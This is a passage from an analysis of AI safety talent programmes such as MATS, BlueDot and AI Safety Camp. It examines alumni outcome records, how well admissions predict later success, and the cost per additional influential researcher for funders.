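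Such lists easily miss people. A researcher at Apollo Research told the camp's organisers that the sixth camp had got him into the field, and that he knew of five other alumni at Apollo. The organisers had known about only some of them. When they checked online profiles, they found six alumni at the company, including two co-founders. The researcher also told them about a follow-up grant of roughly $125,000 that was missing from their records. A list that depends on organisers' memories can therefore understate a programme's success, whereas surveys tend to exaggerate it because successful people reply.

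The same researcher thought the camp's effect on him was probably large. He knew of no other formal programme at the time that could have replaced it, and he said that work he began there still influenced Apollo's research. His account is stronger evidence than a name that appears on two alumni lists, because he explains what the camp contributed. It is also compatible with Hobbhahn crediting MATS, since the camp may have supplied some of Apollo's researchers and ideas.

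Selection is a smaller problem for the camp than for MATS. About 220 people a year applied to the camp from 2022 to 2024, and its ninth edition had 150 participants, including project leads. More than half of the applicants must have got in, whereas MATS made offers to about 5% of its applicants for summer 2026. It is therefore harder to argue that the camp's successful alumni were simply the applicants who looked best on paper, though they all selected themselves by applying.

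The six people at Apollo are 2.4% of the 251 participants, and the two co-founders are 0.8%. Both figures are lower limits, because Apollo is only one employer. They exclude the 150 people in the ninth edition and anyone since.

### BlueDot's course of 2022

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* is the most complete follow-up of an introductory course. It traces all 342 people who were offered a place that year, out of 450 applications. BlueDot judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It then searched online for each person's professional profiles, websites and blog posts, and sent out a survey in January 2024. It concluded that 123 of the 342 were now working roughly full time on AI safety, which is 36% (BlueDot gives 37%).

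Looking alumni up is a good way to handle survey non-response, since people who don't answer may still have public profiles. But BlueDot would miss people who keep their work private, and could be misled by profiles that emphasise AI safety more than the person's job does.

The denominator also includes people who may never have attended. In 2022 BlueDot had no reliable record of who came to the discussions or did the reading, so the 36% is the share of everyone offered a place. The share among those who completed the course might be higher. BlueDot also could not check whether people who attended every week were more likely to enter the field than those who dropped out after the first week.

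BlueDot went further than most programmes in trying to separate its effect from its alumni's existing plans. Of the 105 people who had moved into the field, 85 had already said on their application that they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plans. BlueDot compared these people's original plans with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and judged that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course.

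| Status of the 342 people offered a place | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety | 18 | 5% |
| Entered the field, having already wanted to | 85 | 25% |
| Entered the field, having had other plans or none | 20 | 6% |
| Not working on AI safety in 2024, as far as BlueDot could tell | 219 | 64% |

(The table assumes that the first 18 stayed in the field.)

The 6% is the best available estimate of how many people the course recruited, but it may be too high. Someone with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 could have changed their mind because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. BlueDot compared each person's plans before and after, so it would credit the course with some of the effect of other events in those two years. "Most of the 20" could also mean as few as 11, or 3% of the people offered a place.

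BlueDot's judgement is close to 80,000 Hours' assumption that BlueDot deserved credit for a tenth of its alumni's careers. Between 11 and 20 recruits would be 9–16% of the 123 people working in the field.

BlueDot claims to have made the other 85 more effective and sped up their careers. The value depends on how much time they saved, which BlueDot did not report. If each started six months earlier, the course added about 43 years of work. That might be worth less than 20 new careers that last for decades, but it could be worth more to someone who thinks the next few years will be decisive.

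BlueDot could have made its evidence much stronger with little extra effort by looking up the 108 of the 450 applicants it did not offer places to in the same way, since it had their CVs or profiles on file. They would have been weaker on average than the people who got in, but if 30% of them had also entered the field, the course's 36% would be much less impressive.

### University groups

Student groups report the least about their alumni, even though respondents to Open Philanthropy's surveys named university groups more often than any of these programmes. Most report how many people joined or what they published, rather than where members went afterwards.

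The Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, two of the best-known groups, described in an early report how they grew in three months from about 15 students who met weekly to read papers into two large organisations with an introductory course. Several organisers worked on this almost full time. MIT's group struggled to keep people coming, possibly because it began too late in the term. The organisers also thought they had put too much effort into introducing beginners to AI safety, at the expense of machine-learning engineering and reading groups for experienced members.

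The MIT group, MIT AI Alignment, has since become much larger and now reports more than 300 active members, more than 1,300 people in its online community and 43 papers by members and alumni. The papers may include work that alumni did years later under other mentors. The group doesn't report how many members took jobs in AI safety. Its active members probably include many who occasionally attend a talk, as well as some who spend most of their free time on research.

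The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, at a university outside the four that received most of the credit in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, reported outcomes more directly. It had accepted more than 150 people into its introductory courses and had between 50 and 100 active members. More than 15 members had entered paid fellowships or full-time jobs since its previous update. That is about 10% of those accepted, if the two figures cover the same period, or 15–30% of active members. Either rate would be impressive for a student club, but the group counts summer fellowships together with permanent jobs, which are very different outcomes.

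The Georgia Tech organisers advise other groups to look for promising people during the introductory course and then give them a lot of individual time. The older students at Harvard did the same for Gabriel Wu. This may well be the best use of an organiser's time, but if organisers spend most of their time on people who already look likely to succeed, we cannot tell from the group's records how much of those people's later success is due to the organisers' help and how much to good selection.

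### Working in the field and leading it

Nearly all these figures count anyone who works on AI safety, from team leaders to event organisers, rather than only influential researchers. When BlueDot first published the results of its 2022 course, one reader objected that BlueDot was equating work on AI safety with having an effect.

People in the field disagree about which jobs are good outcomes. MATS advertises its alumni who work at OpenAI, while AI Safety Camp's organisers have said they consider jobs there harmful on balance and are seriously concerned about jobs at other leading AI companies. The camp might therefore count an alumnus joining OpenAI's safety team as a failure, although MATS would count it as a success.

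Founders are the only influential people these programmes count at all regularly. MATS's 10% would be about 28 people, and the start-ups it names include Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Atla AI, Theorem and Workshop Labs. Since founders count as influential researchers, the yield of MATS's earlier rounds could be around 10%. That would be far above the camp's known 0.8% or ESPR's roughly 0.25%, which rests on Nanda alone. But the true gap is probably much smaller, because MATS has counted its founders, while the other two figures include only people mentioned in public sources.

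The 10% figure could also overstate or understate alumni's influence. It includes co-founders of small companies whose work few other researchers use, but leaves out alumni who lead a team inside a large company or who devised a method that others have adopted. A better count would name each person and state what they lead or originated, so that outsiders could check it.

An average may also be the wrong measure. In a discussion of the summer 2023 round, someone replying for MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows accounted for most of the programme's impact. If this were true of a round with 60 fellows and six of the other 55 left the field, the share still working in it would fall by ten percentage points, but the total impact would hardly change. If the best two left instead, the share would fall by only about three points, but much of the round's value might be lost.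 A funder who believes talent is heavy-tailed should therefore pay little attention to whether the figure is 70% or 80%.

BlueDot and the university groups don't publish how many of their alumni are founders or team leaders. Some surely are, because so many people have passed through these programmes. Kidd, who co-leads MATS, is one known example.

### One person on several lists

Kidd's student group in Queensland, the AI Safety Fundamentals course and MATS could each fairly list him as an alumnus. That is fine when each describes its own record, but adding the lists together would count him three times. The total would overstate how many researchers the programmes have produced and could lead readers to underestimate how many entered the field without one.

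Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 60 took an introductory course, 40 did a fellowship, and 25 did both. Then 60 + 40 − 25 = 75 people attended at least one programme, and 25 attended neither. Adding the course's coverage of 60% to the fellowship's 40% would wrongly suggest that nobody entered the field another way, because it counts the people who did both twice.

A researcher who looked up alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, found that 139 of 647 people (21%) had done at least one other fellowship. Among 218 MATS alumni, 33 had done another fellowship beforehand and 15 did one afterwards. MATS shared the most alumni with SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors (13 people), followed by AI Safety Camp (nine) and ARENA, a technical bootcamp (seven). The true overlap must be larger, because the researcher relied on what people listed on their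 profiles and left out most introductory courses and student groups.

The field's totals also suggest that alumni lists overlap heavily or use loose definitions. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working full time on AI safety in 2025 at roughly a thousand, and gives about the same number for BlueDot alumni in such jobs. The field has probably grown since 2025, and BlueDot probably counts a wider range of jobs, because otherwise almost everyone in the field would be a BlueDot alumnus. Even so, several hundred MATS alumni also work in the field, and many of them must be on BlueDot's list too.

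Double counting can happen within a single programme too. MATS's publication record has 584 entries for rounds 5.0 to 9.0, but only 382 fellows when each person is counted once, in their latest round. Most of the difference is probably due to people who did both a main round and its extension. Treating each entry as a separate person would overstate the number of fellows by about half.

The overlap also means that several programmes can count the same person as a success. When a Georgia Tech student wins a place on a paid fellowship, the student group records a good outcome. If the student then does a second fellowship and finds a job, both fellowships can record one too, so three organisations report a success for one new researcher. Earlier programmes, by contrast, may get no credit. By the time someone becomes well known, their profile may list only their most prestigious fellowship and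 omit the reading group that first interested them in the field.

Splitting the credit equally would make the totals add up, since a person who attended a group, a course and a fellowship would count as a third of a researcher for each. But the fellowship would get the same credit whether it changed the person's life or only gave them a place to work over the summer. A programme would also lose credit whenever one of its alumni attended something else afterwards. Asking people what each programme changed, as BlueDot did in its survey, is slower but more informative.

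### Missing comparison groups

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* recently reviewed 17 programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp, BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and found that none had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. The evaluator had long experience of assessing programmes but was new to AI safety and had no connection with any of those reviewed.

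Many of the programmes could compare their alumni with the applicants they rejected, because they already have the names. MATS turned down more than 2,000 people for summer 2026, including nearly 500 who had reached the final stage. Some of them must have been almost as strong as the people who got in, and most will have public profiles in two or three years. An assistant could then find out where they went in a few weeks.

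The table collects the main records. "Not stated" means the programme gave no response rate with its figures, and rates marked "about" are estimates from the programme's published totals.

| Programme | Intake | Response rate | Outcome measured | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | About 155 alumni | 46% | 78% in alignment jobs or independent research | None |
| MATS, 2025 survey | About 450 alumni | About 27% | 64% of 106 respondents had published since MATS | None |
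| MATS, graduates before 2025 | About 280 | Not stated | 80% working in AI safety or security; 10% co-founded start-ups | None |
| MATS, 2024 extension | 36 | 50% | 61% working full time on AI safety after about five months | None |
| AI Safety Camp, first eight editions | 251 | No survey; organisers' records | Six people at Apollo Research, including two co-founders | None |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 342 offers | Not stated; BlueDot looked everyone up online | 36% working full time on AI safety; up to 6% because of the course | None; BlueDot used people's earlier plans |
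| MIT AI Alignment | More than 300 active members | Not stated | 43 papers by members and alumni | None |
| Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative | More than 150 accepted | Not stated | More than 15 in paid fellowships or full-time jobs | None |

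## Whether selectors can recognise future researchers

A talent search works only if selectors can recognise ability before candidates have done the work. Nobody has tested this directly for influential AI safety researchers, because that would require scoring thousands of people and waiting a decade or more. There is some indirect evidence. MATS's records make it possible to compare how fellows looked as applicants with how they performed in the programme, two student groups have made the same comparison for a discussion course, and two economists have followed young mathematicians into middle age.

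The MATS evidence comes from the May 2026 analysis of its admissions, which also covers what fellows published. The analysis is unsigned, has not been peer reviewed and is on a separate website from MATS's own. Its author had access to the applications, the mentors' ratings and the fellows' later publications, so presumably works for or with MATS. On its main website, MATS says it selects about 4–7% of applicants and describes stages for its winter 2027 round similar to those in the analysis, but neither page confirms the results about prediction.

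### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Applicants began by describing their background and motivation and choosing broad areas of research, such as theory or policy. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and language models then graded the rest against a rubric. Applicants who scored well applied to particular mentors, who often set interviews or work tests before ranking the people they wanted. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

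| Point reached | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

In empirical research, the most popular area, research skill made up 50% of the rubric score, technical skill 35% and soft skills 15%. Mathematics was a fifth of technical skill, or 7% of the total. The rubric also marked down research experience in other fields, by as much as 40% if the field was distant from the mentor's. That makes sense for a three-month project, but Christiano and Olah might both have lost points, since Christiano learned to do research in theoretical computer science and Olah's first large project was 3D printing.

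Mentors also disagreed about what to look for. According to MATS, interpretability mentors gave the most weight to mathematics and research skill, while control mentors preferred software engineering and soft skills. One mentor could therefore rank an applicant near the top while another left them off the list.

The rubric agreed fairly well with the mentors. The usual measure of this is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked had a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen applicant whom nobody ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The rubric's AUC was 0.82 across all applicants and 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. The higher figure is partly circular, because the rubric decided who reached the mentors. Both figures measure only how far two sets of selectors agreed.

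### What the applications predicted

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict from fellows' applications how their mentors would later rate them. Mentors in earlier rounds had rated their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and the analysis averaged the four ratings. It measured success by R², the share of the differences between fellows' ratings that a statistical model can account for. An R² of 0% means the model does no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 100% means it gets every rating exactly right.

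The model for the seventh round used five features: a coding score, level of education, and three counts of the skills on a person's CV, sorted by depth of experience. The next two rounds added application reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

| Round | Fellows | Features | R² | R² expected from random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
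| Seventh | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% |
| Eighth | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% |
| Ninth | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% |

The last column isn't in the analysis. A model with enough features can fit any set of ratings, even if the features are meaningless. With k random features and n fellows, the expected R² is k ÷ (n − 1), or 5 ÷ 56 = 9% for the seventh round. The real features did no better. After the standard correction, R² is about 0%, 23% and 12% for the three rounds.

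MATS summarises these results as "under 25%", but two of its three figures are higher, at 34% and 26%. The author may have meant the average of the three, which is 23%. The summary is true after the correction, but the analysis does not include that correction.

The human readers' scores seem to have provided most of the predictive power. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the readers' four scores alone gave an R² of 16% for 86 fellows in the eighth round and 18% for 59 in the ninth. A language model's counts of each person's skills gave 5% and 6%, barely more than chance. This comparison doesn't fully test the 2026 process, which turned such counts into more detailed scores that nobody has calculated for the older applications. Still, an experienced reader may notice things that a list of skills leaves out.

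The coding test, a commercial one called CodeSignal, did worse. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that it predicted admission with an AUC of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 in the three rounds, probably because reviewers looked at the scores when deciding whom to admit. Among the people they admitted, the correlation between coding score and mentor's rating was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Fellows with higher coding scores did not tend to get better ratings from their mentors.

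References were only slightly more useful. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from the ninth round. Mentors gave the 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the others, but having such a referee did not improve the model's predictions once it included the readers' scores. Mentors rated fellows with a referee from academic machine learning half a point lower than the rest. That difference could be due to chance, because the analysis compared seven kinds of referee.

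Publications are a more objective outcome than ratings. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* used application features to predict which fellows would later publish, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 across four rounds. These AUCs are *in-sample*, meaning that the author tested each model on the same fellows used to build it. The groups were also small, with 21 to 87 fellows, and only 13 fellows in the largest group had published. By a rough calculation, a model given nine random numbers per fellow would have an in-sample AUC of about 0.75 for that group, close to the actual 0.753. A fair test would build the model on one round and test it on the next.

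The mentors' ratings are also an imperfect target. Mentors who rated a fellow highly on one of the four qualities tended to rate them highly on the others, and MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation. If half the variation in ratings came from mentors' moods, standards and personal liking, even a perfect predictor of ability could reach an R² of only 50%. MATS also scores fellows' research plans, and those scores correlate only weakly with the mentors' ratings. So people who have seen a fellow's work still disagree about who is best, which makes it less surprising that an application form can't identify the best fellows.

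Mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows stayed between about 7.2 and 7.5 from the sixth round to the ninth, although MATS changed how it selected fellows. The author takes this to mean that the pool of applicants limits the quality of fellows more than the selection method does. But mentors may rate each fellow relative to others they know, in which case the average would stay at about 7 even if the fellows in later rounds were better.

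### Why good predictors look weak among fellows

All the tests against ratings and publications left out the people whom MATS turned down. Suppose coding ability varies enormously among applicants, and MATS admits only good coders. The remaining differences in coding are then small, and a fellow's rating will depend mostly on other things, even if a poor coder would have failed completely. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Its effect on a correlation is:

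r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, r′ is the correlation among those admitted, and u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. If r = 0.5 and u = 0.4, then r′ = 0.2 ÷ √0.79, or about 0.23. The score would then explain 25% of the differences among applicants but only 5% among those admitted.

| Correlation among applicants | Among fellows, u = 0.4 | Among fellows, u = 0.6 | Among fellows, u = 0.8 |
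|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

A programme that admitted the top 8% of applicants on a single score would get a u of about 0.4. MATS admits a smaller share but weighs many things, so its u for any one score is probably higher. The analysis doesn't report u.

Because of range restriction, the MATS results provide little evidence about how well an application separates the strongest of 2,203 applicants from the weakest. If u were 0.6, for example, the corrected R² of 12–23% in the eighth and ninth rounds would correspond to roughly 27–46% among all applicants. The results do show that MATS had trouble telling which of its fellows would do best. The author similarly called fine ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork". This is the more worrying kind of failure for a talent search, which is meant to find the best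 few.

It is hard to judge a rubric using applicants who have already been strictly selected, as MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* shows most clearly. Anthropic and OpenAI, which run a joint group of mentors within MATS, set their own five-hour test of research engineering. Among the 87 applicants who completed it, the correlation between test score and rubric score was 0.05, with a plausible range of −0.17 to 0.26. That range is too wide to distinguish a useless rubric, which would show a correlation of 0, from a good one, which might show 0.23 after strict selection.

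The coding test's result is harder to explain by range restriction. Combining the three rounds gives a correlation of roughly −0.09, with a plausible range of about −0.23 to 0.05. Even if u were as low as 0.4, the top of that range would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.12 among applicants. But the formula assumes that selectors used the coding score alone. They may have admitted a mediocre coder only when something else stood out, such as an excellent paper. Fellows with low coding scores would then have other strengths that raised their ratings, and a useful test could show no correlation or a slightly negative one.

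The author recommended that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. MATS still lists a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for empirical applicants in its winter 2027 round, although this may be a different test. MATS could find out whether such a test is worth the applicants' time by admitting a few people with low scores, perhaps by lottery, and seeing how they do.

MATS says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied numerous times, which is some evidence that selectors make mistakes. Either the earlier selectors missed these candidates or the candidates improved in the meantime, and the analysis couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Both are reasons to put less trust in an early rejection.

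### Interviews at Yale and the London School of Economics

Student groups have tried to select people using less information than MATS has. For several years, the effective altruism group at Yale interviewed applicants for its introductory discussion course, scored them from 1 to 5 on several qualities and admitted about 15 at a time. The organisers noticed that a few people who had barely qualified for admission were becoming some of the most active members. They reviewed four rounds and ranked each participant by later engagement, from those who became president of the group to those who dropped out and never came back.

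| Round | Interviewed | Correlation between interview score and engagement | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The ranges are too wide to conclude much from any single round. Pooling the rounds, assuming 15 participants in each, gives a correlation of about −0.05, with a range of roughly −0.3 to 0.2. Range restriction was milder than at MATS because the group admitted most of the people it interviewed in the two spring rounds. If interview scores had a correlation of 0.5 with engagement among everyone interviewed, the correlation among those admitted should still have been about 0.3 or more. Interview scores were therefore probably at most a modest predictor of engagement.

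The organisers could not check what the people they had rejected went on to do. They knew of perhaps three who later became involved, all of whom had reapplied and taken the course. After seeing the results, the group decided to accept everyone above a basic standard and guarantee a later place to anyone it had no room for.

The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) had too many applicants to interview individually, so it interviewed them four to six at a time. Applicants discussed an article, estimated the number of piano tuners in London and argued about a moral trade-off while an organiser took notes. The group rejected about 60% of applicants. It later compared the interview scores and written application marks of those it admitted with how much they contributed to discussions and how often they came to other events.

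Interview scores predicted how well people did overall and especially in discussions. Prior knowledge of effective altruism also predicted overall performance, but less strongly. Marks for altruism, academic promise, open-mindedness and commitment predicted neither. The total application score explained 35% of the variance in overall performance (R²), and a model that weighted each mark separately explained 69%.

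The second figure is probably misleading, although it looks much better than anything at MATS. The LSE group's R² of 35% was statistically significant at the 10% level but not at 5%, which implies only about ten participants. Six random marks would be expected to explain about two-thirds of the differences among ten people. The interview result is more believable because it appeared in several versions of the analysis, but the organisers who scored the interviews seem also to have judged the discussions, so a good first impression could have affected both judgments.

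The LSE interview may have predicted performance in discussions because it was itself a discussion. If so, selectors may do better by watching people do a small amount of the actual work than by asking about their character. MATS does this on a larger scale when it chooses fellows for its extension. According to *Applying to MATS*, the decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of what the fellow produced in the first 12 weeks. But about three-quarters of fellows continue, so MATS uses this much better evidence to turn away relatively few people.

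Neither student group was looking for researchers. Someone who becomes president of a university society has shown commitment and a talent for organising, but a brilliant student who studied alone instead would have ranked near the bottom. The LSE group also found that people it admitted were 35% more likely to engage with the society than those it rejected, but the difference disappeared once it took application scores into account. The difference therefore looks like a selection effect, although the group measured engagement only while the course was running.

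### Olympiad scores and mathematical research

The best evidence for early talent searches comes from mathematics. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends up to six contestants, all under 20, to solve six problems worth 42 points in total. The study recorded who later took a doctorate in mathematics, what they published up to 2015 and how often others cited it.

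Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The average score was 16 and the standard deviation was 11, so a contestant who scored one standard deviation higher than another was about 11 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate. Overall, 22% of contestants earned one. Points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on the easy ones.

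These differences are impressive because everyone in the study had already made a national team. Range restriction should have hidden much of the relationship, but it was still visible because the study had thousands of contestants. Each of the MATS tests had fewer than 100 fellows. The study also began with everyone who competed, including those who later left mathematics.

The gap was widest at the very top. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as graduates of ten leading doctoral programmes. The ratio depends on very few people, since only about nine of the 4,710 won the medal. But it supports the assumption behind SPARC's early use of contest results, that a test at 17 or 18 can identify people with an unusually high chance of doing exceptional work.

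The study does not measure how many future mathematicians the contests miss, and the economists stress that many people become excellent mathematicians without doing well in contests or even enjoying them. Most contestants also did not take a doctorate in mathematics. Even among gold medallists only about 38% did, so exceptional ability at school often did not lead to a research career in the same subject.

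Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate than those from rich countries with the same score, and they produced 34% fewer publications. Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why, but weaker universities, a need to earn money and different reasons for competing could all contribute. A search based only on contest results would find these students, but many would probably also need a route into research.

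Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case, because olympiad contestants do actual mathematics, so the contest resembles the job more closely than it would for most careers. But the economists point out that contestants work alone for a few hours on problems known to have solutions, whereas research requires people to form their own concepts and hypotheses. Olympiads resemble AI safety work even less, since much of it consists of running experiments on large models with other people, and founding an organisation takes skills that no olympiad measures.

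The MATS data are weak evidence in the same direction. Among the 87 applicants who took the five-hour engineering test, those with higher marks for mathematics did slightly worse (correlation −0.17, plausible range −0.37 to 0.05). But strict selection could have produced that result, and the test was mainly about engineering.

Some parts of the field depend on mathematics. In the MATS listing for summer 2026, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, asks for a strong mathematical background, and another mentor looks for people who combine mathematical and philosophical skill. Of the 126 people who received offers that summer, 36 had chosen theory as one of their areas. An olympiad medal is probably a better guide to ability in that kind of work than in research engineering or running a team.

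A medal also can't show whether a student will care about AI safety. The mathematicians in the study were already drawn to their subject, while a camp meant to produce safety researchers has to interest its students in a new one. The olympiad publishes its contestants' names, so anyone with a good list of influential researchers could estimate how often contest winners make that change by counting how many of the researchers had competed.

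## What the records imply for funding

A funder choosing between a camp for gifted teenagers and a fellowship for adults needs to compare what each spends to produce one more influential researcher. Suppose a programme costs C and takes n people, each of whom has a chance p₁ of becoming influential with the programme and p₀ without it. Then:

cost per additional influential researcher = C / [n(p₁ − p₀)]

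The programme's counterfactual effect on one person is p₁ − p₀, and multiplying this by n gives the number of influential researchers the programme adds. C comes from budgets and n from admissions figures. A programme could estimate p₁, its yield, by tracing all its alumni, but no programme has measured p₀.

### A camp and a fellowship

Suppose a camp costs $350,000 a year for 30 students and raises each student's chance of becoming an influential researcher from 1% to 3%. It then adds 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 influential researchers a year, at about $583,000 each. The cost, enrolment and probabilities are all assumptions. The budget comes to $11,667 per student, more than twice what SPARC's organisers say they spend, which leaves money to pay instructors who now work for little or nothing.

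Kidd, raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, wrote that each additional fellow costs $40,800. That is 3.5 times the camp's cost per person, so to match the camp, the fellowship would have to raise each fellow's chance by 3.5 times as much, or 7.0 percentage points (40,800 ÷ 583,333).

The fellowship could conceivably reach seven points. If MATS's claim that 10% of its earlier graduates co-founded start-ups is a fair guide to p₁, the fellowship matches the camp when p₀ is 3%. For each programme, the table changes only the assumed p₀.

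| Programme | Chance with it | Chance without it | Rise | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp | 3% | 0.5% | 2.5 points | $467,000 |
| Camp | 3% | 1% | 2 points | $583,000 |
| Camp | 3% | 2% | 1 point | $1,167,000 |
| Fellowship | 10% | 1% | 9 points | $453,000 |
| Fellowship | 10% | 3% | 7 points | $583,000 |
| Fellowship | 10% | 8% | 2 points | $2,040,000 |

Of the nine ways to pair a camp row with a fellowship row, each programme is cheaper in four, and they tie in one. A complete list of each programme's successful alumni would not change this, because it would help only with p₁.

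p₀ may be higher for fellows, because many had already decided to work on AI safety when they applied, and some, like Hobbhahn, had prepared for years. But founding an organisation is much harder than entering the field, and a committed person with no mentor or colleagues may rarely do it. A funder could reasonably accept any of the three fellowship rows.

The example probably overstates what a large donor can buy. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. At $583,000 each, that would pay for about 257 additional influential researchers in one year, in a field that had only a little over a thousand full-time workers across all roles. Much of the money was for other purposes, such as conferences, journalism and policy careers. Even so, either the typical grant costs far more than $583,000 per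 influential researcher, or most of its value comes from people who never become influential in this sense.

Timing also matters, because a fellow can found an organisation within a year, as Hobbhahn did, while a 17-year-old at a camp will probably need 9 to 13 years. Suppose a donor thinks a fellow has an 80% chance of reaching a leading position in time to affect how AI turns out, and a camper has a 30% chance. Dividing by those chances raises the fellowship's figure from $583,000 to $729,000 and the camp's to $1.9 million.

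### What the next place buys

Kidd's figure is the cost of one more fellow, while the 10% is an average over people MATS admitted years ago. Together they support expansion only if the next fellow would gain as much as the average past one.

Suppose 100 fellows gain seven percentage points each, and the programme then adds 20 who gain only three. The first 100 produce seven additional influential researchers and the other 20 produce 0.6. The cost per additional researcher across all 120 is about $644,000, not much higher than before. But the 20 new places cost $816,000, or $1.36 million per additional researcher, which an evaluation of the whole programme would not show.

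People disagree about how much worse the next fellow would be. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods, and kept 50 of the 61 responses. The median respondent valued one extra technical researcher from a programme like MATS the same as $125,000 for a good grantmaker to spend. The answers varied widely, and the question asked about a typical researcher from the programme rather than a marginal one.

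A commenter writing as part of the MATS team pointed out that even a rounded value of $100,000 was four or five times the cost of adding a fellow at the time. That implies a cost of $20,000 to $25,000, which seems to have roughly doubled since. Another commenter objected that the marginal graduate must be worse than the median one, since a programme with less money would leave out its weakest fellows.

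The first commenter replied that nobody can rank applicants from best to worst. Each mentor chooses by their own criteria, and mentors seldom compete for the same people. An extra place often lets MATS support a mentor it would otherwise have turned away. Fellows' later work had also repeatedly been better or worse than the team expected. The sixth round was larger than any before it and, according to mentors, its fellows were also more skilled on average.

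MATS's admissions for summer 2026 give this reply some support. Mentors ranked 189 applicants and MATS made 126 offers, so 63 applicants whom at least one group of mentors wanted did not get one. It is hard to tell from applications which fellows will do best, so some of the 63 were probably as good as those who got in. But the reply is weaker for a very large expansion, which would eventually run out of good mentors and of applicants whom any mentor wants.

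The value of one fellow also depends on how much of the total impact comes from a few researchers. The commenter from the MATS team thought that researchers who fit the survey's description of "exceptional" might differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more, and cited Christiano as an example of one at the top. If that is roughly right, a funder could pay for fellows for years before finding one of those few.

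### Camps, groups and fellowships together

Fellowships depend on people whom somebody else has already introduced to the field. In 2023 MATS expected its fellows to know as much as a graduate of the AI Safety Fundamentals course, and advertised mainly by word of mouth, on job boards and in online AI safety communities. Kidd's figure of $40,800 does not include the cost of the reading groups and courses that prepared those applicants. If funders closed those groups and courses to pay for more fellowships, MATS would have more places but, after a year or two, fewer good applicants to fill them.

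Conversely, a camp or university group that makes a gifted student want to work on AI safety achieves little if the student cannot find a mentor. The figures in the next example are the assumed chances that one student becomes influential.

| | No fellowship | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| No camp | 1% | 3% |
| Camp | 3% | 10% |

By itself, the camp adds two percentage points. If the student can go on to a fellowship, the camp adds seven, raising the chance from 3% to 10%. The fellowship likewise adds seven points for a student who has been to the camp. Those gains sum to 14, but the two programmes together add only nine points. Each programme can truthfully tell its donors that seven points depend on it, but a donor who funds both should use the combined figure of nine.

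Programmes can also be substitutes, as ESPR and the Cambridge group may have been for Nanda, and then paying for the second adds very little. The best programme to fund therefore depends on what other funders already support and on which stage is turning away good people, so a funder cannot rank the programmes once and give all the money to the top one.

At present that stage may be mentoring or management. MATS planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows in summer 2026, so it needs almost one more mentor for each extra fellow. Suppose a mentor spends half a day a week on a fellow for 12 weeks, or six working days, and the mentor's research is worth $500,000 a year to the field. The mentor's time then costs about $13,000 per fellow. Unless MATS already pays for that time, including it would raise the cost of a place to about $54,000 and the effect needed to match the camp to 9.2 points. SPARC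 had the same hidden cost when Christiano and Steinhardt taught there.

There is also a shortage of people to run programmes. According to 80,000 Hours, one round of a policy fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy institute, drew thousands of applications, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Kairos and Constellation expected programmes to train about 2,000 fellows for research in 2026 and only about 300 for other work. Funding more research places could worsen that imbalance, while one good organiser might make dozens of existing places more useful.

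### Wide intake or early search

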